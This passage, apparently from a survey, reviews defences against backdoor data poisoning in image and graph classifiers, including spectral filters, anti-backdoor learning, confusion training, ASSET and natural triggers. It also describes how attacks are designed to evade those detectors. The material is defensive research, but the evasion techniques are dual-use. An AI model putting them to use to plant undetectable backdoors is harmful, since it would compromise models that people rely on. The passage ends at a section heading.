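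Tran and colleagues prove that the method works when the groups are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The score separates the groups, with few errors, if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the group averages. With 5% poison, the averages must lie about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. Weaker separation may also be enough, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary. But it reflects a real difficulty with rare poison, which is that a handful of images has little influence on the direction $v$.

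In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 or 500 poisoned images were enough for the method to find most of them. Usually ten or fewer remained after deletion. The grey pixel on aeroplanes was the hardest case, with 57 of 250 remaining. Even so, retraining after the deletion cut the share of triggered aeroplanes classified as birds from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. The remaining images were too few to recreate the backdoor. Merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets did not hide the poison.

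The same method failed when applied directly to pixels, so the separation comes from training. In a later test on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, the filter deleted its fixed quota of images, 15% of the total, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

### Attacks that make the groups overlap

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examined six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images. In every case, the poisoned images formed a visibly separate group within the target class. The paper then introduced two attacks designed to suppress this separation by poisoning the data, without any control over training.

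They ran four detectors on all eight attacks. SCAn and SPECTRE, both from 2021, improve on the older filters by estimating how clean data are distributed. The detector columns give the percentage of poisoned images each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
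| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.8% |
| Faint picture blended over the image (Blend) | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 5.7% |
| Different trigger in each image (ISSBA) | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 1.0% |
| Different trigger in each image (Dynamic) | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 7.7% |
| Correct labels (CL) | 0.40 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 1.6% |
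| Works on one source class only (TaCT) | 0.29 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.7% |
| New attack, blended trigger | 0.11 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 69.0% |
| New attack, patch triggers | 0.09 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8% |

The first six rows support latent separability, but not every detector built on it succeeded. Activation clustering missed the blended trigger completely, even though the poisoned images formed their own group. This is probably because k-means tends to divide data into clusters of similar size, and the 150 poisoned images made up only about 3% of the target class, far less than in the 2018 experiments. SPECTRE, by contrast, removed at least 96% of the poison in all six cases.

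No detector removed more than 13.3% of the poisoned images from either of the two new attacks, so deletion and retraining did little to lower the attack success rates. Before any defence, those rates were 76.5% for the blended trigger and 97.5% for the patches.

The new attacks weaken the link between trigger and label. In a standard attack, every training image with the trigger has the target label. The network can fit all of these images with one strong internal signal that overrides the rest of the image, and this signal sets the poisoned images apart. In the new attacks, many images with the trigger keep their correct labels. A network that always predicted the target class when the trigger was present would get those images wrong. It has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image, so the activations of a poisoned image also reflect its ordinary content. The triggers in the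 training data also vary, which spreads out the activations of the poisoned images.

Adding correctly labelled images that carry the trigger makes the attack harder to detect but less effective. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of these images from zero to 150 for the blended trigger, SPECTRE's detection rate fell from 67.3% to 6.9%, and the attack success rate without a defence fell from 89.0% to 76.5%. The attacks became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images grew to 1,000, because so many repetitions make the trigger statistically prominent however the images are labelled.

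The researchers still found a difference between the poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to draw the best straight boundary between the two groups. The total variation distance $d$ was smaller than before but still above zero, and the detectors could not find the difference without that information.

How far the groups overlap also depends on the defender's network. The table shows results for ResNet-20, which has 270,000 adjustable weights. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, used the larger ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. With that network, SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the poison from the new blended attack on CIFAR-10 and 77.8% from the new patch attack. It caught none from either attack on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Latent separability therefore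 depends on the trigger, dataset and network together, so a defender who sees it in one setting cannot count on it in another.

### Sample-specific, warped and clean-label triggers

Other triggers were not designed to evade latent filters but still remove particular clues. The ResNet-18 experiments test three detectors that rely on such clues. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the model's prediction. STRIP lays other images over the input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. A frequency detector looks for artefacts in the image's fine patterns. The table gives the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method found, again averaged over three runs.

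| Trigger | SentiNet | STRIP | Frequency | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sample-specific (ISSBA) | 9.7 | 67.4 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Sample-specific (Dynamic) | 100 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 0 | 68.0 | 100 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Correct labels (CL) | 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
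| Correct labels, wave pattern (SIG) | 34.0 | 97.5 | 41.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Sample-specific triggers differ from image to image, so a defender cannot find the pattern in one image and search for copies in the rest. This hurts methods that try to reconstruct a single reusable trigger. A latent filter may still find the poisoned images, because the network may represent many different triggers in a similar way. SPECTRE found over 90% of the poisoned images for both sample-specific attacks.

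**Warped triggers** bend the image slightly and add nothing to it, so SentiNet has no patch to locate. The frequency detector found almost none of the warped images. Latent filters did much better on CIFAR-10, but one of them, spectral signatures, deleted 48% of the clean images to catch 87.2% of the poisoned ones. On traffic signs, activation clustering and SPECTRE found none of the warped images, while SCAn found 93.1%.

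Clean-label triggers are added to images whose labels are correct. Activation clustering's most reliable check depends on wrong labels, since it tests whether a new model assigns the suspicious images to another class. A poisoned photograph of a cat labelled "cat" already has the class that the new model should assign. Chen and colleagues' explanation for why poisoned and clean images form separate groups is also weaker here, because both now share the features of the target class.

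Correct labels alone did not guarantee that an attack would evade detection, as the last two rows show. The wave pattern still produced a strong signal of its own. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already described a clean-label attack that left little separation between poisoned and clean images. The paper tested a spectral filter and gave it the advantage of knowing the target class, which contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, although a random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. In the best case, the filter found almost half of the poisoned images. So the six attacks that supported latent separability in 2022 did not cover every kind of attack already available.

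### Anti-backdoor learning

The model-based filters above search for traces of a backdoor after the model has learned it. The defender also controls training, and can use it to make poisoned images easier to tell apart from clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) relies on the model learning poisoned images faster, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of cats. In nine attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the images' labels, fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In six of those attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

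Deleting the images with low loss is not enough on its own, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and many clean ones eventually reach a low one. Anti-backdoor learning, or ABL, therefore widens the gap first:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, hold the loss of ordinary images near a threshold $\gamma = 0.5$, at which the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. Whenever the loss on an image drops below the threshold, training reverses and pushes it up again. Poisoned images tend to fall through the threshold anyway, because the model learns them so fast.
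2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining passes, train normally on the other 99% while raising the loss on the isolated images, which makes the model unlearn the link between trigger and target class.

With $\ell$ for the loss on one image and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell\big]\quad\text{early, and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]\quad\text{later.}$$

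ABL needs to find only some of the poisoned images. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, 500 correctly isolated examples can train the model to ignore the trigger in the other 4,500. ABL also needs no trusted clean data. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% and slightly raised average clean accuracy, from 83.6% to 84.8%. A simple patch attack succeeded only 5.0% of the time even when half of the training data were poisoned.

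Removal was least effective against triggers that blend into an image or vary between images. Attacks still succeeded 16.2% of the time with the blended trigger, 18.5% with a sample-specific one and 29.8% with one that combines features of ordinary images. Li and colleagues suggest that blended triggers resemble natural artefacts, which also occur in clean images.

ABL did worse when Qi and colleagues repeated the test with a larger network and about the lowest poisoning rates at which each attack still worked. Both groups tested these six attacks on CIFAR-10:

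| Attack | ASR after ABL, Li and colleagues (10% poison) | ASR after ABL, Qi and colleagues (lower rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Optimised patch (Trojan) | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Blended picture (Blend) | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Correct labels (CL) | 0% | 13.8% |
| Correct labels, wave pattern (SIG) | 0.1% | 29.0% |
| Sample-specific (Dynamic) | 18.5% | 95.8% |

In the repeat test, four more attacks kept success rates of 95% or more. These were the other sample-specific attack, the attack restricted to one source class, and the two attacks built to weaken the link between trigger and label. The method assumes that the loss on poisoned images falls early. The last two attacks break this assumption because the model cannot learn poisoned images quickly if the trigger no longer determines the label.

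A low poisoning rate also causes Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) to train the model to misclassify clean images. If 150 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and ABL isolates 500, at least 350 of the isolated images are clean. Against the new blended attack, clean accuracy was 85.7% with ABL and 94.0% without a defence. Graph researchers have since adopted ABL as a baseline for their own defences.

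### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues proposed their own method for making poisoned images stand out, called confusion training. The defender erases everything the model has learned except the backdoor, rather than waiting for the model to learn the backdoor faster than the rest. This requires a small set of images without triggers (2,000 in the main experiments). The defender doesn't need to label them because the first model can.

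1. Train a model normally on the poisoned data.
2. Continue training on a mixture of the poisoned data and the trusted images, but give the trusted images random wrong labels and draw new ones at every step.
3. Set aside the images with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, and repeat the process on the rest. Poison becomes more concentrated in each round.
4. Flag every image whose given label the final model still predicts.

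The training loss at each step is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{poisoned data}}+(\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{wrong labels}}}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels have more influence than the data under inspection. They break the link between a cat's appearance and the label "cat". The trusted images contain no trigger, so nothing breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. A model that can no longer recognise a cat but still predicts the label of one particular photograph has probably relied on a trigger.

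Against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, the method found 94% to 100% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After deletion and retraining, every attack succeeded less than 4% of the time, including the group's own attacks on latent separability. The method also worked on the full ImageNet collection of 1.3 million images, where it found over 99% of the poison from three conventional attacks and removed only 0.1% of the clean data. It worked on files for a malware classifier as well.

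Those results depend on the number of trusted images and the network used. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, the share of clean images wrongly flagged rose as high as 21.4%, although retraining still gave accuracy above 91% and an attack success rate of at most 5.2%. The defence gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train. A defender can avoid this problem by cleaning the data with a suitable small network and then training any other model on the remaining data.

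Confusion training assumes that the model can still fit the backdoor after losing its ordinary knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested this assumption with triggers whose target label depends on the image's true class, and with image rotation, which adds no foreign pattern. The detection rate dropped to 86.6% for the first attack and 83.6% for the second, which was still enough to reduce their success rates to 5.7% and 7.2%.

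A trigger made from features of the target class is harder to detect, because confusion weakens those features along with the rest and the poisoned images become as difficult to fit as the clean ones. The same should happen to a trigger that occurs naturally in the trusted images, such as the hats in Khaddaj and colleagues' example. Some trusted pictures with hats would receive labels other than "cat", so the model would unlearn the association that the defender wants to expose.

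### ASSET

In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested seven existing detectors, including confusion training. All of them missed a clean-label attack that adds imperceptible noise to a few images and closely ties the trigger to the features of the target class. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' success against clean-label attacks, because the triggers in their tests were separate patterns added to correctly labelled images, which the model could learn without the features of the class.

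ASSET also uses a small trusted set without labels, but it applies two opposing pressures to the model. One lowers a loss on the trusted set, and the other raises the same loss on the whole training set:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{trusted}}(\theta)-L_{\text{training}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Clean training images resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects on their loss roughly cancel. Nothing in the trusted set counteracts the rise in loss for poisoned images, so a high loss marks an image as suspicious. In ABL, by contrast, suspicious images have an unusually low loss.

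The simple version fails when there is little poison or when the model learns the poison no faster than the clean images. The upward pressure on the loss then exceeds the downward pressure for all images, so clean images end up with a high loss too. ASSET therefore runs a preliminary round of the same procedure to select the most suspicious images, then raises the loss only on those. This smaller set contains a much lower proportion of clean images, so the downward pressure can again keep their loss low. Unlike the spectral method, ASSET adapts its cutoff to the data, so the defender does not have to guess how many images are poisoned.

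Pan and colleagues compared the methods in 56 attack settings and report that only ASSET detected poison reliably in all of them, including the clean-label attack that defeated the others. Some settings used training methods that are now common. In transfer learning, developers adapt an existing model to new data. Poisoned images stood out less in these models than in models trained from scratch, and filters based on internal representations lost much of their accuracy. In self-supervised learning, a model first learns from images without labels. The older detectors found less than 26% of the poison there on average, even after the researchers adapted them to work without labels.

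ASSET depends mainly on its trusted set, which must resemble the clean training data and contain no trigger. If the trigger is a pattern that ordinary images share, lowering the loss on the trusted images may also lower it on the poisoned ones, in which case the two pressures on the loss cancel for both clean and poisoned images. ASSET also assumes that at most half of the training data is poisoned.

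### Causality-inspired training

Another approach, a causality-inspired defence, treats the attack as a confounder, which is a factor that creates a link between two things without one causing the other. The attacker's decision to poison an image produces both the trigger and the target label, so the model learns to predict the label from the trigger. The defence tries to train a model on the part of the image that determines its class.

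This defence uses two models and doesn't require the defender to decide which images to delete. The first model is trained only briefly, so that it learns the backdoor and little else. The second then learns to classify the images, with a penalty for any statistical dependence between its internal representation and the first model's. Its training also gives more weight to images that the first model classifies poorly, since these are less likely to be poisoned.

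This design, like ABL, assumes that a model learns a backdoor before it learns ordinary features. A trigger that the model learns slowly undermines the design, because the first model then does not capture the backdoor clearly enough for the second to avoid it. If the trigger is made of genuine class features, the penalty discourages the second model from using information it needs, which is likely to reduce clean accuracy.

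### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The comparisons above date from 2018 to 2023, and most of them use small photographs and small networks. Researchers still use the older filters, but with less confidence than the first papers expressed. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues judge that spectral and activation filters work against many attacks with wrong labels and visible patches, but that many classical tools work poorly against triggers that change from image to image. The earlier experiments suggest that these sample-specific triggers reliably defeat a search for one reusable pattern, but that a latent filter can still catch them when the network represents them similarly.

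Researchers are also still developing spectral signatures outside image classification. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adjusts the method for models that process code. All the attacks in its experiments had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

Most backdoor experiments on image classifiers use the same trigger, or the same way of generating triggers, in training and testing. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead poisons the training data with one trigger and activates the backdoor with a family of others that the model has never seen. It reports high success rates across several datasets, networks and defences. A filter applied before training still has only one pattern to find, but a defender who finds that pattern later, and blocks it at test time or repairs the model against it alone, may leave the other triggers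 working.

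## Trigger-like features found in ordinary images

In most of the experiments above, researchers designed a trigger and added it to existing pictures. A trigger can also be an object that was already in the scene, such as glasses or a chain-link fence. Some patterns in ordinary data steer a model's predictions without any poisoning. Both cases are difficult for removal-based defences, because the images they would have to delete are normal photographs.

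### Semantic triggers

A semantic trigger is a natural attribute of the scene. Abbasi and colleagues give glasses and plausible-looking stickers as examples. A background such as snow or a shift in colour, such as the orange tint of evening light, can also be a trigger. A poisoned picture looks normal to a person, although its label may be wrong.

Suppose a face-recognition dataset contains 10,000 photographs, 2,000 of which show people with glasses. An attacker adds 100 more photographs of various people with glasses and labels them all with the name of one employee. If the defender deletes every photograph that shows glasses, this removes the 100 poisoned ones but also 2,000 valid ones. The model is then retrained without any examples of people with glasses and will probably recognise such people less reliably.

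The 2,000 valid photographs also weaken the backdoor, as correctly labelled images with the trigger did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The defender therefore needs to find the 100 poisoned photographs among 2,100, and can't use the glasses to do it because all 2,100 show them. Deleting every image with the trigger can do more harm when the trigger is a background. If most photographs of huskies show snow, deleting the snowy ones removes most of the class.

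An attacker who uses a real object as the trigger does not have to edit the image before it reaches the model. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies a cup of coffee as "human" when a plant stands beside it. However, real objects are less dependable than digital patterns. Abbasi and colleagues report that sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts can be highly effective triggers under many conditions, but that the effect varies with the object's placement, the viewpoint and the image quality.

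### Searching datasets for everyday triggers

Few researchers had studied physical triggers, partly because doing so required taking new photographs. One earlier collection of about 3,000 images in ten classes took months to make. Wenger and colleagues instead looked for suitable photographs in two existing datasets, ImageNet and Open Images. Open Images contains about 1.7 million photographs, with an average of 9.8 object labels each.

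Their search treats the dataset as a graph:

1. List the objects in every picture. Open Images already has these labels. ImageNet gives each picture only one, so the researchers used additional labels from an object-recognition model.
2. Make each type of object a node, and link two objects if they appear together in enough pictures.
3. Rank the objects by centrality, a measure of how well connected a node is. Betweenness centrality, for example, counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node.
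4. For each high-ranking object, choose a group of its neighbours that rarely appear with one another. Otherwise the model might come to associate the target class with one of them and not with the trigger.
5. Keep the object as a candidate if at least five classes remain, each with 200 pictures without the object and 50 with it.

The researchers dropped people and body parts from the candidates because these appear in so many pictures that they would often activate a backdoor by accident. Betweenness centrality still produced 15 candidates in ImageNet, including jeans, doormats, pillows, rulers and hay, and four in Open Images: wheels, chairs, glasses and jeans. Some of the links are easy to understand, such as doormats appearing with several breeds of dog, and chain-link fences with tigers, cougars and red wolves, presumably in zoos.

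To test the candidates, Wenger and colleagues selected photographs that contained a trigger object and changed their labels to a target class. These photographs made up 20% of the training data. The table shows averages for the three highest-ranking triggers in Open Images and for several triggers in ImageNet.

| | Open Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a backdoor | 79% | 81% |
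| Clean accuracy with a backdoor | 72% | 70% |
| Attack success rate without a backdoor | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate with a backdoor | 68% | 58% |

Everyday objects can therefore act as triggers, but these attacks were weaker and easier to notice than most digital ones. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice a drop of 7 to 11 percentage points in clean accuracy. In an earlier dataset of specially taken photographs, attacks using a bright sticker as the trigger succeeded 84% of the time with the same share of poisoned data.

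In what Wenger and colleagues call "natural backdoor datasets", the photographs are natural and the backdoor comes from the changed labels. The success rate was 0% without a backdoor, as models trained on correct labels did not put pictures with jeans in the target class. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because every training picture chosen to contain the trigger carried the target label. Someone who slipped a few mislabelled pictures of jeans into a large dataset would have to overcome the effect of all the correctly labelled ones.

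### How existing defences handled physical objects

Wenger and colleagues tested five defences on models with six of these triggers. Four appeared in the experiments above. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, looks for an unusually small pattern that makes the model give images of every class the same label.

| Defence | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Models for which it identified the target class | 16% |
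| Activation clustering | Poisoned pictures found | 9.7% |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned pictures found | 65.0% |
| STRIP | Poisoned pictures found | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | Triggered pictures in which it highlighted part of the trigger object | 56.9% |

Spectral signatures found most of the poison, but deleting the flagged pictures and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average, probably because too many poisoned pictures remained. A dataset with ten classes, 250 clean pictures in each and 20% poison contains 625 poisoned pictures, so a filter that misses 35% of them leaves about 219. In Tran and colleagues' hardest case, only 57 poisoned pictures remained, and the backdoor did not return.

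The amount of poison may also be part of the reason the filters did badly. All the poisoned pictures carry one label, so in such a dataset they outnumber the target class's own clean pictures by more than two to one. The spectral signatures method relies on poison being a minority of the class, as does activation clustering when it uses cluster size to identify poison. The same filters might do better or worse against a few hundred mislabelled pictures in a class of 5,000.

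Wenger and colleagues tested SentiNet under best-case conditions, giving it the correct target class and 25 pictures per dataset that were known to contain the trigger. They checked by eye whether the region it marked as important for the prediction included any part of the trigger object. It did in 82.6% of pictures for chairs but only 28.0% for wheels. A complete version of SentiNet would first have to find the suspicious pictures itself. It is also designed for small triggers, while a chain-link fence can stretch across the whole picture.

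### Features that steer predictions without poisoning

Unlike the jeans, some features can become triggers without false labels because they already correlate with a label in the data. Researchers call such a feature spurious if it tends to accompany a class but is not part of it, such as snow in photos of huskies.

Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet for spurious features using principal component analysis, which is related to the spectral method, and visualised the results so that people could judge them. They confirmed that a feature was harmful by showing that a picture containing only that feature was enough to make a model predict the class. They collected such pictures in Spurious ImageNet, a test set for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier relies on spurious features.

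Neuhaus and colleagues started from a trained network, whereas Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, started from the data and searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. Mandal and colleagues call the patterns that can mislead a model "statistical adversaries". Such a search can find links by chance. Testing 1,000 patterns against ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes a million comparisons, so a test that is wrong once in 1,000 times would report about 1,000 links that do not exist. They used statistical controls to remove random correlations before testing the remaining patterns on models.

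They found that these signals changed predictions directly and predictably. The comparison with generic image corruptions is more informative, since almost any damage to an image can make a model err. The signals had more targeted effects than such corruptions, so they did more than make the image harder to recognise. This is still a weaker finding than a high attack success rate, because a signal can raise the score of a class without making that class the model's first choice.

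The signals also worked across different network architectures, and Mandal and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset rather than from the peculiarities of one model. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had earlier found that image networks' ability to classify is closely connected to their vulnerability to misleading changes, and that single changes which mislead a network on many images are associated with particular classes. If so, a developer cannot remove the vulnerable features without losing some accuracy.

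### Triggers in models from trusted sources

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) downloaded trained models, 40 image classifiers and 14 language models, from sources they trusted. They tested whether each model already responded to triggers like those in 20 known attacks. For each kind of attack, they used optimisation to search for a trigger that changed most predictions to a chosen class and was no larger than the one planted in that attack.

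The search found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model classify 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images as the target class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patches succeeded 88.3% of the time on average and the best blended patterns 86.4%, but the best warps only 31.5%. Tao and colleagues say warps did worse because such distortions do not occur in the real world.

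They conclude that the main cause is the composition of the training data. In one test, they trained three models, each on a different random 80% of CIFAR-10, and found patch triggers for each. A trigger found on one model worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. However, the three training sets overlap heavily, so this is an easy test of transfer.

A test with two very different architectures gave more mixed results. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. A trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4% of the time on that network and 72.4% on the ResNet-50. It contained recognisable features of the target class, whereas the ResNet-50 triggers looked like random pixels. The 315 triggers therefore probably include both features present in the data and patterns that exploit one type of network.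 These patterns may be easy to tell from ordinary data even though no attacker planted them.

Removal-based defences have no poisoned samples to delete in these models. STRIP, which inspects inputs at test time, protected only 4 of 20 ImageNet models against patches that worked on every class. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on freshly generated patch triggers was more effective, reducing the success rate of patches from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The retrained model still failed every time against composite triggers, which replace half of the picture with part of an image from another class. It is doubtful whether that should count as a failure, since a person might also hesitate over a picture that is half cat and half aeroplane.

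None of these studies measures how often attackers use natural triggers. Wenger and colleagues looked for objects that an attacker could use and did the mislabelling themselves. Mandal and colleagues studied an ordinary dataset, and Tao and colleagues chose models they had no reason to suspect. A lack of known cases would not show that such attacks are rare, because an investigator who found mislabelled pictures of people in jeans could easily attribute them to careless labelling.

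### Intent or effect

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by its effect, whether or not anyone planted it. A model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but a single rule for changing inputs makes it put most inputs of some class in a chosen wrong class, while a person would still classify them as before. They compare this with software, where a security hole is a vulnerability whether a criminal or a careless programmer put it there. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) also uses the word broadly. It presents a "backdoor attack" called BADAAS that alters no training data or weights, although it acknowledges that the vast majority of such attacks assume that someone installs the backdoor.

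This definition suits a developer testing a model before release. A triggered mistake does the same harm whatever its origin, and the developer can test for it without knowing the model's history. Intent is also hard to establish. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a developer cannot tell a planted trigger from a natural feature using the data alone.

But defining a backdoor by its effect makes the word less useful for describing tampering. All 54 models in Tao and colleagues' study would count as backdoored, so the label would no longer distinguish a compromised model from a normal one. The definition also covers much of what researchers already study as adversarial patches and universal perturbations, which are patterns that mislead an untampered model on many inputs. Neural Cleanse found 24 of these triggers in the downloaded models, and a company that took such a finding as proof of sabotage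 would accuse an honest supplier.

For removal-based defences, the source of the rule matters more than whether anyone intended it. If a careless annotator had mislabelled the pictures of jeans, the model would have learned the same rule, and deleting those pictures would have been the right remedy. But if a model has learned a spurious feature from thousands of correctly labelled photographs, deleting them discards good data. It makes more sense to add pictures that break the link between the feature and the label, or to correct the model. Neuhaus and colleagues do the latter with SpuFix, which reduces a classifier's dependence on known spurious features without new labels or retraining.

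## Experiments on graphs: which triggers the filters catch and miss

Most experiments on graph backdoors use one or both of two filters, Prune and outlier detection (OD). Prune measures how similar the two nodes joined by an edge are, and OD measures how unusual each node is. Each filter works well against triggers that stand out on the property it measures, but poorly against triggers designed to look normal on it. Unless noted otherwise, the experiments below use the benchmark graphs introduced earlier.

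### Prune: similarity between connected nodes

Dai and colleagues developed Prune after examining two attacks from 2021, SBA and GTA. SBA attaches a small random subgraph to each victim node. SBA-Samp takes the trigger nodes' features from real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real features. GTA trains a second neural network, the trigger generator, to produce a different trigger for each victim. The generator is trained only to make the attack succeed, so nothing keeps its trigger nodes similar to the nodes they attach to.

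Prune computes the cosine similarity of the features $x_u$ and $x_v$ at the two ends of each edge,

$$\cos(x_u,x_v)=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

and cuts the 10% of edges with the lowest values. A stricter version also discards the labels of the nodes at the ends of those edges, since an attacker may have falsified them. Dai and colleagues tested both versions on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 victims:

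| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, Prune | ASR, Prune and label removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

Prune lowered clean accuracy on the poisoned graphs by about one percentage point. The 2,400 victims are more than four times the 565 that later studies allowed on this graph. GTA depended on having so many, as its ASR was only 37.4% with 80 victims.

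*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measured the mismatch that Prune exploits by scoring how similar each node is to its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.83 for clean nodes and −0.10 for GTA's trigger nodes. On Cora, the averages were 0.18 and −0.12. The negative average on Cora suggests a simpler check, which is to look for negative feature values. Cora's features record which words a paper contains, so they are never negative, and neither is the cosine similarity of two real papers. Unless the researchers shifted the features beforehand, GTA's trigger nodes must contain negative values.

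Dai and colleagues then designed an attack, UGBA, to withstand Prune. UGBA requires high cosine similarity on every edge inside the trigger and on the edge to the victim. It also chooses its training victims to be representative of the graph, so it needs fewer of them. On OGB-arxiv, its trigger nodes had an average similarity to their neighbours of 0.80, close to the figure for clean nodes. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Prune had little effect on UGBA. With Prune applied, the attack's success rate went from 96.1% to 97.4% on Cora, from 93.2% to 91.0% on PubMed and from 97.4% to 94.8% on OGB-arxiv.

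### Outlier detection: reconstruction error

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose a victim node has the features (1, 0) and a high second feature is typical of the target class. A trigger node with the features (10, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the victim, so Prune would probably keep the edge. Averaging the two nodes' features gives (5.5, 1), which raises the victim's second feature by 1. A trigger node pointing in the same direction but with length 1, about (0.98, 0.20), would raise it by only 0.1. UGBA does not limit the size of the features, so its generator can use very large values to amplify a small difference in direction.

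Zhang and Dai showed that a filter sensitive to size catches these triggers. Their OD filter is the autoencoder filter described earlier. The autoencoder, called DOMINANT, tries to rebuild each node's features and links, and gives node $i$ the score

$$\alpha\,\|x_i-\hat x_i\|+(1-\alpha)\,\|a_i-\hat a_i\|$$

where $x_i$ lists the node's features, $a_i$ lists its links, the hats mark the rebuilt versions, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two errors. A node with features ten times the usual size tends to have a large first term, whatever their direction.

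Zhang and Dai tested OD on the older attacks and on their own attack, DPGBA, whose generator they trained to evade a detector. They ran the experiment five times on each of three types of graph neural network. The table gives the average ASR without a defence, then with OD.

| Graph | SBA-Gen | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 45.3% → 44.1% | 91.6% → 0% | 95.1% → 0% | 96.7% → 93.9% |
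| PubMed | 34.4% → 33.5% | 88.1% → 0% | 92.5% → 0% | 92.6% → 91.8% |
| Flickr | 0% → 0% | 88.6% → 0% | 94.9% → 0% | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 43.4% → 42.3% | 92.5% → 0% | 98.2% → 0% | 95.1% → 92.4% |

OD stopped GTA and UGBA on all four graphs but lowered DPGBA's success rate by less than three percentage points. It also had little effect on SBA-Gen, whose features are designed to resemble real ones, but that attack was weak even without OD.

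The filter also strips trigger nodes at test time, so the trained models may still have contained backdoors despite the zeros. Even a clean model would normally score above zero, because it misclassifies about 16% of nodes on Cora and would probably put a few of them in the target class. The evaluation may have counted every stripped trigger as a failed attack. Other groups have since reported different OD scores for some of these attacks.

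### Why trigger generators drift towards outliers

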